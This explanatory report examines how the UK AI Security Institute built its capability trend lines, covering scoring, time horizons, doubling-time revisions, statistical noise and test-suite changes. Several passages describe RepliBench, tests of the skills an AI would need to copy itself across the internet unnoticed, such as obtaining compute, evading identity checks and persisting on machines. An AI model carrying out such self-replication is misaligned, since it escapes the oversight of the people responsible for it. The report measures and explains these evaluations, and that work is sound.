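# Can two years of tests on unnamed AI models support a capability trend line?

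## How the UK AI Security Institute built its trend lines

A capability trend line plots the test scores of successive AI models against their release dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a set of such lines on 18 December 2025, based on two years of its own testing of more than 30 models. The lines rose quickly in every field AISI had examined, from hacking to laboratory biology. AISI did not say which models the points represent.

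A trend line can rise because the models got better, because the tests changed, or because the testers gave later models better tools and more room to work. How much AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report) can show about the pace of AI therefore depends on how AISI made the lines and what it held fixed.

### The institute and its reasons for publishing

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the next step after the Frontier AI Taskforce, an earlier state body for AI safety. Its job was to examine and test new types of AI, and its findings would inform regulation. AISI took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*.

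AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. It does not act as a regulator, and its work with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

Before December 2025, AISI published little of its results. It posted a first technical update in May 2024, and late that year it published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its American counterpart. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had mostly shared its findings within government and with AI companies. It decided to publish more because it thought the public needed accessible data on such a fast-moving technology.

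The UK government said in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the findings would inform policy decisions, guide work with developers and help the country stay ahead of fast-changing risks. In a press release the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it said that the Trends Report was not meant to make policy recommendations, predict the future or assess real-world risk today. These statements are slightly in tension, because staying ahead of a risk requires some view of where the trend is heading. Officials who use the trend lines for that purpose will be extrapolating from them, despite the disclaimer.

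### What AISI puts to the test

The institute tests models, which are programs that companies train on very large amounts of text until they can continue whatever text a user gives them. ChatGPT is a product that runs on OpenAI's models. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at its release date. Training produces saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a company can swap the checkpoint behind a product name without changing the name. Two people who test "the same model" some months apart may therefore be testing different checkpoints.

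A model by itself only produces text. To break into a practice server, it needs software called a scaffold, which runs its text as commands on a command line, returns the output to the model and repeats until the task ends. A model inside a scaffold is called an agent. Some scaffolds are a simple loop with one or two tools, while others have long instructions and many tools, and have been tuned for weeks to one kind of task.

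Tuning of that sort is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It happens after training and does not change the model itself; a better prompt can be enough. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that testers who do this work badly will underestimate what people could use the model for.

AISI also sets a token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write on one task. It explains that evaluators cap tokens, steps, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. In the work described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained hacking exercises. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing fails the task, even if it was on the right track.

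AISI compares models with two kinds of human expert baseline. For question sets, the baseline is the score that people with doctorates or equivalent experience get on the same questions. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry because AISI wrote the questions to be hard. For practical tasks, the baseline is the time a skilled person would need. The Trends Report used expert estimates of those times. By May 2026, AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks in the narrow cyber suite and still relied on estimates for the rest.

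### From a test to a point on the chart

AISI focused on general-purpose language models from 2022 to October 2025 that represented the frontier and that people were likely to use where the stakes are high. It added open models, which anyone can download, where they seemed relevant. The horizontal axis of the charts covers nearly four years, but AISI only started its two years of testing in November 2023, so it must have tested the 2022 models about a year or more after their release.

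Most of the capability lines rest on three kinds of test, one of which is the question set. AISI has a private set for biology and another for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. According to AISI, a typical answer is 100 to 400 words long, and other language models do most of the grading. Because the questions are open-ended, a model can't reach the right answer by ruling out wrong ones, as it could in a multiple-choice test.

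In the long written tasks, a model must write a full protocol, with step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An automated judge scores each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one component that the experiment would fail without. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check whether those with good scores worked.

Agent tasks require a model to act. Some are software jobs, which AISI sorted by how long a human expert would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer. Others are cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. AISI runs its hardest cyber tests in a cyber range, a simulated network where the agent must carry out a long chain of steps. AISI also uses RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help,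 such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a bank's identity checks. The Trends Report gives results for 11 of these tests.

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so one attempt is weak evidence of a model's ability. AISI normally let each model try each task ten times, or 20 times for questions that came with laboratory images, and took the share of successes as the model's rate on that task. It then averaged the rates over all the tasks in the test. For example, if a model solves a test's five tasks in 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0 of its ten attempts, its rates are 100%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 0%, and its score is 50%. A model that solved every task five times in ten would also score 50%, so you cannot tell from the score whether a model is reliable on some tasks or inconsistent on all of them. For the science questions, AISI also divided the score by the experts'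 score, so 1.0 on the chart means the model matched the experts.

AISI then plotted each score at the date the company first released the model. For some models from before 2025, it had tested a later checkpoint, so it acknowledges that the charts may understate the pace of improvement in places.

The last step is to draw a best-so-far line, which shows the highest score any model had reached by each date. If four models come out one after another and score 10%, 30%, 20% and 50%, the line runs 10%, 30%, 30%, 50%. It can stay flat or rise but never fall, even if later models score lower. It also includes only models that AISI tested, so a strong model the institute did not test has no effect on it.

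The chart for cyber tasks needed an extra step. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time an expert would need. It then calculated a doubling time from the growth of these estimates. AISI borrowed the method from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

### The headline results

| What AISI measured | Early result | Latest result |
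|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, third quarter of 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | under 5%, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on 11 self-replication tests | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | under 10 minutes, early 2023 | over an hour, mid-2025 |
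| Score on biology questions against experts | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |

Officials quoted the cyber figure most readily. The government's press release puts success on apprentice-level tasks at under 9% in 2023, while AISI's own summary starts at just over 10% in early 2024. The two are compatible because the dates differ. Most of the climb to 50% took place within about a year, since a chart label in the PDF edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) puts the first average above 20% in the last quarter of 2024. AISI defines "apprentice" inconsistently, as less than a year of experience in its list of milestones and as one to three years in its glossary. The first success on any expert-level task, the sort that calls for ten or more years in the field, came in the second quarter of 2025.

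AISI gives an exact average of 42% on the software tasks for mid-2025. These tasks were well scoped and had a clear finish, and AISI sorted them by how long experts estimated they would take.

The summary's self-replication figure, "from 5% to 60%", is the average score of the best models on separate, simplified exercises. It is not the chance that a model could copy itself and escape. Two models passed 60%. The top scores in the third quarter of 2025 ranged from 84% on obtaining computing power to 46% on replicating onto it, and a model in the wild would have to do all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI says that models are currently unlikely to manage this in real conditions.

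AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled roughly every eight months. It calls this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter and progress faster. Its opening summary describes the trend less precisely as "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The doubling was in task length, not success rate, which cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%.

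Experts with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions. A model 60% above them therefore gets about 61% of the available marks, which is still some way from full marks.

### The limits AISI states, and what has followed

AISI cautions that the Trends Report is not a forecast, that it may leave out very recent models, and that good results in a controlled test may not carry over to ordinary use, where cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a system into existing work also matter. It asks readers not to make much of small differences between points. The report doesn't name models or companies because AISI wanted to show broad trends, not rank developers. AISI also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to avoid helping anyone misuse them.

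Of AISI's cautions, the most relevant to the slope is that it may be underestimating the most that models can do. It often lacked access to tools for fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), gave models less computing power during the tests than they could have used, and did not always build a special scaffold. The points may therefore be too low. The slope is still right if they are too low by the same amount throughout, but wrong if the gap grew or shrank between 2023 and 2025. AISI's caution leaves open whether the gap changed.

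AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, and the government's press release also described it as a regular publication, but neither gave a date. AISI's blog index, with posts up to 26 October 2026, a little over ten months after the first edition, listed no second edition.

The index did list many posts on single topics, and these often name the models. They include evaluations of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with an American government body in July. A May 2026 post revised a headline number, the cyber doubling time. In November 2025 AISI had estimated it at eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI wrote in the post that by February its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 and requiring 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the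 faster trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new pace or a one-off jump. The index shows no comparable revision of the chemistry, biology or self-replication lines, the public versions of which still end in 2025.

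## What a trend line claims about how capable models are and how fast they improve

Readers can take three claims from one of AISI's trend lines. The first is about level, that some model could do at least this much by a given date. The second is about rate, such as task length doubling every eight months. The third is about coverage, that the models on the line were the best available at the time. The evidence is much stronger for the levels than for the rates, and the scores alone cannot show whether the models were the best available.

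One sound test of one model is enough to show that AI has reached a given level of capability. AISI's figure of 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks would stand even if the institute had overlooked a stronger model, since the claim is only that some model got that far. Whether the tests cover the most capable models depends on which models the testers chose and could get access to. METR asks readers not to treat its page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record of them. After its May 2026 update, the page had no figure for GPT-5.5, which AISI had already tested.

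Gaps in coverage can distort a rate. If the testers missed the best model of 2023, their line starts too low and progress looks too fast. If they missed the best model of 2025, progress looks too slow. Coverage is only one of the things a rate needs, though. Written out as an argument, the case for a rate has four premises:

1. The tests measured the same ability throughout.
2. The testers ran early and late models under comparable conditions.
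3. The models on the line were the leaders at their dates.
4. The curve that the testers fitted has the right shape.

If all four hold, capability grew at the rate the curve shows. If one fails, the line may still slope upward and every level on it may still be correct, but the doubling time will be wrong.

### Why low scores are safe for levels but not for rates

AISI says it may be underestimating what models can do. That is harmless for a claim about a model's capability level, because a tester who draws out too little of the model's ability will report a number below the true one, and the model can still do at least that much.

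Underestimating capability distorts the measured rate of improvement when the proportional shortfall changes over time. Suppose the best model at one date can handle tasks that take an expert 8 minutes, and the best model 24 months later can handle tasks that take 64 minutes. That is three doublings, so the true doubling time is 8 months. If poor early tools led testers to measure the first model at 4 minutes, they would count four doublings and report a doubling time of 6 months. If they instead measured the first model correctly and the second at 32 minutes, they would count two doublings and report 12 months. If they measured both at half their true values, they would still get the correct 8 months.

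In general, if testers pick up a fraction u of each model's true horizon, then

measured doublings = true doublings + log₂(u late ÷ u early)

An error that stays the same size cancels out, and one that shrinks or grows over time goes straight into the slope.

AISI's description of eight months as an upper bound therefore depends on later scores being further below the truth than early ones. AISI's notes partly support this, since it used later checkpoints for some older models, which may put early points too high and make growth look too slow. AISI has also found that recent models gain the most from token budgets larger than its tests allow. Better scaffolds over the same two years would have the opposite effect, making growth look too fast.

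A claim about a model's level can still be true if the testing was weak, but it may be wrong if the grader was lenient, tasks leaked into the model's training data, or an expert thought a 30-minute task takes an hour. The last error matters for time horizons, which are measured in minutes of human work. AISI says its expert estimates could be too high or too low.

### How a time horizon is calculated

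METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The calculation has two stages. In the first, the testers take one model and look at how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. They fit an S-shaped curve to that fall, using the logarithm of the task length, so that the step from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as the step from 5 to 10 hours. In Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR, the curve amounts to

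p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit supplies the other two numbers. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance is exactly 50%, and β is how steeply success falls away on either side of it. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other level of reliability, and for 80% it comes to

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if β is 1, but only 6 minutes if the curve is shallower and β is 0.6. The two horizons double at the same pace as long as β stays the same from model to model. If later models have shallower curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

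In the second stage, the testers plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can have far better or worse than even odds on individual tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

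The endpoints in the Trends Report, under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025, are consistent with AISI's eight-month doubling time but too loosely stated to confirm it. Going from exactly 10 minutes to exactly 60 over those roughly 30 months would be a sixfold rise, or about 2.6 doublings of between 11 and 12 months each. Since the true start was below 10 and the true end above 60, the real doubling time must have been shorter. Doubling every eight months would require a rise of about 13 times, for example from 5 minutes to 67, which the endpoints allow. AISI got the eight-month figure by fitting all the points in between, so a reader who has only the published endpoints can't reproduce it.

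### How much of the rise could be luck

A best-so-far line can rise after a lucky score but never falls after an unlucky one, so it tends to rise even if no model is better than the last. Suppose 30 models come out one after another, each with a true success rate of 30%, and each tries 70 tasks ten times. A model's score over those 700 attempts will typically miss 30% by about 1.7 points. The best of the 30 scores will on average be about 33.5%, roughly two of those misses above the true rate. The line would step up about three times after the first model, and readers would see about 3.5 points of progress even though the models had not improved.

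AISI reports that the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% to 50%, a gain more than ten times as large as 30 random draws from the same distribution would produce.

The calculation treats the ten attempts at a task as independent, but in practice they are not. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. If all ten attempts always had the same outcome, each model in the example would in effect have 70 attempts instead of 700, and the expected best score would rise to about 41%. Luck also has a larger effect on tests with fewer tasks. With 11 tasks, as in AISI's self-replication chart, and ten independent attempts at each, the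 best of 30 equal models would beat the true rate by about nine points. That is enough to explain a small step on the chart, but only a small part of the climb from under 5% to over 60%.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster for purely mechanical reasons, according to *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI reran its analysis with a line that climbs gradually between record-setting models instead of jumping at each one, and its main conclusions held.

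### What the error bars include

Some charts in the Trends Report have error bars. To calculate them, AISI took a model's success rate on each task and divided the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The bars show roughly how far the average success rate might move if AISI had picked other tasks of the same kind.

If a model tries each of five tasks ten times and succeeds 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0 times, its average is 50% and the error bar extends about 20 points either side. If it instead succeeded five times on every task, the error bar would be zero because the success rates would all be the same, even though rerunning the 50 attempts would typically shift its score by about seven points.

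The error bars leave out most of what could distort a trend, including the effects of tools and budgets, errors in the human times, and the luck in taking the best score so far. The formula also counts each task as separate evidence, which makes the bars too narrow if several tasks test nearly the same skill. For comparing two models, the bars can be too wide, because both models faced the same tasks and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Thomas Kwa, who helped devise METR's method, made this point about time horizons in a January 2026 note for METR, but added that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

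AISI used a fuller method for its May 2026 chart of cyber horizons. It randomly resampled the tasks and attempts 1,000 times, recalculated the horizon each time and plotted the range of results. The range reflects chance in individual attempts as well as the choice of tasks, but not errors in the human times.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's estimate of the cyber doubling time fell from eight months in November to 4.7 months in February. The February estimate uses an 80% reliability threshold, but the November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%, so the stricter threshold probably did not cause the change.

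The gap between the two estimates more likely comes from their starting dates. The horizon chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, while the February estimate begins in late 2024, when companies brought out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If the trend sped up in late 2024, both estimates could be right about the same set of models. At an average of eight months per doubling, the 30 months from early 2023 to mid-2025 contain 3.75 doublings. If the last eight of those months ran at 4.7 months per doubling, they account for 1.7 doublings, which leaves about two for the first 22 months, or nearly 11 months each.

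METR's (2026) January estimates show how much the starting date can change a doubling time. The time horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024, so the latest start made the pace look more than twice as fast as the earliest. AISI's revision, from 8 months to 4.7, is smaller. AISI's post doesn't include a February fit over the whole period or a November fit from late 2024 only, and you would need one of these to tell how much of the revision came from the new start date and how much from the new models.

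It tested whether the result depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This rules out a trend that depends on a single unusual score, a real worry with so few points. It doesn't test the choice of start date, the human times or the tasks, which stay the same whichever model is left out.

Independent evidence supports putting a break in late 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted unseen results. On three of the measures, including METR's horizons, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems with a strict limit on attempts, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI notes that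 the three faster measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies can therefore train models on large numbers of problems. Computers can also easily check answers to many cyber tasks, so a speed-up in AISI's cyber line is plausible, but it would be a mistake to apply the 4.7 months to chemistry or biology.

METR's software results also support the faster figure. AISI fitted a line to them from late 2024 onward, at 80% reliability, and got 4.2 months. The agreement between two separate sets of tasks is good evidence that the pace is not specific to AISI's tasks. It is weaker evidence for the method, because both lines use the same kind of fit and many of the same models.

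The difference between the two rates compounds quickly. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. After a year, that would grow to about 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI could not determine how far Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above both trend lines, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. In July 2026 AISI described the two models as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. AISI had made no prediction and called its curve an imperfect model, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that cyber capabilities were growing "far faster than predicted".

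Officials have continued to describe AI progress as jumps. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled a post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The phrase "step change" describes the level of capability, so it can be accurate whichever doubling time is right.

### Does the method produce the straight line?

The most common objection to time horizons is that the fitting method more or less guarantees a neat exponential. Suppose a test's tasks take from 1 minute to about 17 hours, a range of ten doublings, and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model that solves the shorter half of the tasks gets a horizon of about 32 minutes. One that solves the shortest 60% gets 64 minutes, and one that solves the shortest 70% gets 128. Each extra ten points doubles the horizon, so if scores rise in a straight line by ten points every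 eight months, the horizon doubles every eight months.

The objection is right that the logarithmic scale turns a steady rise in scores into exponential growth, but nothing in the method makes scores rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the testers don't use release dates to fit the horizons. The testers use the dates only to plot the points, so if progress had stalled for a year, the line would have gone flat.

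The logarithm might also suit the subject because of how errors affect long tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple picture in which a long task is a chain of independent steps and fails if any step fails. Halving the error rate per step then roughly doubles the length of the chain a model can finish.

Some doublings in task length represent larger gains in capability than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. AISI's cyber tasks may not follow this pattern, but if they do, part of the rise to over an hour required little improvement in capability.

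The fourth premise, the shape of the curve, is hard to settle from the data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The newest model in their data had a horizon of just under three hours. By March 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which counts against an early plateau. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curve shapes to METR's newer results. They matched the past data about equally well but gave different forecasts. A steady exponential reached a one-month horizon around September 2028, and an accelerating curve reached it around November 2027.

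METR acknowledges that its horizon estimates depend heavily on its own choices. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%, and that the mix of tasks can often double or halve a horizon. Kwa trusts the long-run slope more than any one model's horizon, because METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so errors in the human times barely change the slope. AISI's published cyber trend line covers a much smaller range. Horizons that double every eight months double fewer than four times in 30 months, so a factor-of-two error at one end would add or remove one doubling.

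## Whether the tests stayed the same

A score depends on both the test and the test-taker. If one class averages 35 out of 60 on this year's exam and the next class averages 40 on a new exam, the second class may know more, or its exam may have been easier. Kolen (2025), in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, a teaching module on test scores, warns that it is hard to tell which from raw scores. The same doubt applies to AISI's trend lines, because the institute was still building tests while it collected scores.

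### Two ways to join two tests

Linking means putting scores from two versions of a test on one scale. It only works if the versions share tasks or test-takers.

With shared tasks, testers carry some questions over from the old version of a test to the new one. Suppose two classes take different versions of an exam. Both get 70% on the carried-over questions, but the first class gets 60% on the rest of its exam and the second gets 75%. The classes are about equally good, and the second exam's new questions were easier than the ones they replaced. The method goes wrong if a carried-over question has become easier. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, a paper on a US school survey, describes a science question about acid rain that became easier over several surveys between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the news had covered the subject. A task can likewise become easier for an AI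 model if the solution ends up in its training data.

When the same people take both versions of a test, the gap between their two scores shows how much harder one version is. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, calls this the single-group design. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that people may tire before the second test or pick up hints from the first. AI models don't have these problems, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that they suit the design better than people do. The paper describes splitting large benchmarks into subsets, estimating the difficulty of each subset separately, and adjusting the scales until the same models showed matching patterns of performance on all of them.

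Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that a mistake in converting scores between two versions of a test can affect every score. For a trend line, the worst mistake is one that moves old and new scores by different amounts.

### The false fall in American reading scores

The best-known case of a test change looking like a change in ability comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know. Between the 1984 and 1986 surveys, reading scores appeared to fall steeply for 9- and 17-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds. NAEP staff ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They had also changed parts of the survey between the two years, but Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) concluded in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that nobody could estimate the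 effect of those changes from the existing data.

An expert panel blamed the decline on how NAEP had designed and run the test. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that pupils had sat it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had to answer more background questions. But one of the 15 panellists, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and that changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics, had caused it.

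NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to investigate the 1986 fall in reading scores. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that most of the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, as Rothman (1990) reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". They could not fully explain a slight dip that remained at all three ages, but by 1988 scores were back at their 1984 level.

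The two NAEP surveys shared questions that could have linked their results, but the link failed because the conditions around the questions had changed. For AI models, those conditions include the scaffold and the token budget, so a change in either can make results misleading even when the tasks stay the same.

After this, NAEP split the survey in two. According to Kolen, one part kept the old booklets and procedures in order to track trends, and the other could follow changes in what schools teach. Andrew Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, a paper for NAEP's governing board, describes the dilemma behind the split. Testers who change the test weaken their measure of progress, and those who keep it the same end up measuring what pupils used to learn. He recommends bridge studies, which he grades by quality:

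- Bronze puts a few old questions into the new test.
- Silver gives both the old and the new test at the changeover.
- Gold gives both tests at two successive dates, so that testers can also see whether the gap between the tests is changing.

Bridge studies, which compare the old and new versions of a test, became normal practice at NAEP. *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* compares the two versions of NAEP's trend test from 2004, when NAEP modernised the test and first made accommodations for pupils with disabilities. An AI tester can build a similar bridge by running a few existing models on both the old and the new suite.

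### What AISI discloses about its task sets

The summary charts in the Trends Report come with a note that the tasks in each domain are "representative subsets of our full suite". In the PDF edition, the note covers cyber, autonomy, and chemistry and biology together. The chemistry and biology chart shows just three tasks, each asking for one laboratory protocol. AISI doesn't explain how it chose the subsets or say when it added or dropped tasks.

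The self-replication chart uses 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks and covers four stages, from obtaining a model's weights to persisting on a computer. The choice of tasks could greatly affect the scores. If the best models averaged 60% on the chosen tasks and 20% on the other nine, their score on the full set would be 42%. The rise in the charted line would still be real, but the line would overstate how capable the models were.

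AISI may also have had a good reason for using the subset. If it kept the 11 tasks because every model on the chart had attempted them, the subset makes their results more comparable. Choosing the tasks on which models improved most would be more concerning. AISI could clarify which it did by publishing the selection rule, without revealing anything about the tasks themselves.

The dates suggest that AISI did run old models on newer tasks. Its charts include models from 2022, before the institute existed. The RepliBench dates are stronger evidence, because AISI published the paper in spring 2025 but the chart starts with a model from early 2023. Unless AISI had a much earlier version of the tasks, it tested that model about two years after its release.

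Testing older models late makes a trend line easier to trust. If a tester runs a 2023 model and a 2025 model on the same 2025 tasks, with the same grader and tools, a rise in the score must come from the models or from luck. If the tester had measured each model on tasks from its own year, the two scores would need a link before anyone could compare them.

The approach still has two weaknesses. First, a tester in 2025 will naturally choose tasks that 2025 models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Most of these will be too hard for any 2022 model, so the early part of the line is near zero whether or not models were improving then. This may hide some early progress in the self-replication line, which starts below 5%. Second, newer models could have seen tasks that became public before they were trained, which would make the line too steep. AISI reduces this risk by keeping its biology and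 chemistry questions private and withholding the details of high-risk tasks. It doesn't mark which points on the charts come from late tests.

### Difficulty labels and human times

AISI also plots separate cyber lines for four levels of difficulty, so the lines depend on which label each task has. The Trends Report defines the apprentice level in two conflicting ways. The glossary's definition starts at one year of experience, so someone with six months would probably count as a technical non-expert, the level below. The mismatch may just be loose drafting, and it doesn't affect the slope as long as each task kept one label throughout.

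If AISI moved tasks between levels, however, it could have raised the scores without any model improving. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 40% on 20 apprentice tasks, but only 10% on five of them. Moving those five up to practitioner level raises its apprentice average to 50%. If its average on 20 practitioner tasks was 5%, that rises too, to 6%. AISI could rule this out by stating that it fixed the labels before the first test and applied them to all models.

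The cyber time horizon uses a finer label, the number of minutes an expert needs for each task. By May 2026, AISI had measured this time for over a third of the tasks and estimated it for the rest. It had measured only a few of the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. AISI also acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than the people it timed.

Replacing an estimated human time with a measured one improves the test, but it also changes the scale used to measure the models. If experts needed half the estimated time for the long tasks and the expected time for the short ones, recent horizons would shrink while early ones stayed the same, and the doubling time would lengthen. AISI doesn't say how many measured times it had when it estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, or how many more it had for the 4.7-month estimate in February.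 The later starting date probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates, but changes in the human times could explain some of it.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced the task suite behind its time horizons and published the results from both versions. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. For 26 of the revised tasks, it changed the human time estimate. It also moved to Inspect, the open-source testing software that AISI developed. Comparing the two sets of results is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much a change of tests can change a capability trend.

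METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old suite. It left out the others because companies had withdrawn them, they needed a different scaffold, or they had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The table shows seven models with published horizons on both versions of the suite.

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
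| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new test suite, the older models' results fell and the newer models' results rose, which steepened the trend line. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The effect is larger for some pairs of models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released about 21 months apart. For the same two models, the old suite shows four doublings, or one every 5.2 months, while the new suite shows nearly six, or one every 3.6 months.

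METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It tested the software change separately and found that it explained little, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system. The comparison is imperfect because the two fits use overlapping but not identical sets of models.

The trend since 2019 hardly moved, at 196 days on both versions, partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It joined their old scores to the new ones, so the early part of the line has no link to the later part.

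The new 131-day figure falls just inside the old suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance because, as METR notes, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions of METR's test suite by plotting seven models' new horizons against their old ones on a logarithmic scale and fitting a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving doubling times unchanged. The fitted slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 165 days would become about 137 days, close to what METR found.

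Seven models are too few to estimate the stretch precisely. A study of this size would detect a true stretch of about a fifth only 63% of the time. Costa estimates that testers would need to run about 31 models on both versions to detect a stretch of 10% reliably, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of abilities. That is more than twice as many as METR re-estimated. AISI has tested more than 30 models, which would be roughly enough if it ran them all on both versions of a suite.

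*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) allows testers to present two versions of a test as one linked series only if they run the same systems on both, find that scores shifted by about the same amount and rankings held, and report the evidence. METR ran the same systems on both and reported the evidence, but the scores didn't shift evenly. By that standard, nobody should plot the old and new horizons as one series without a warning.

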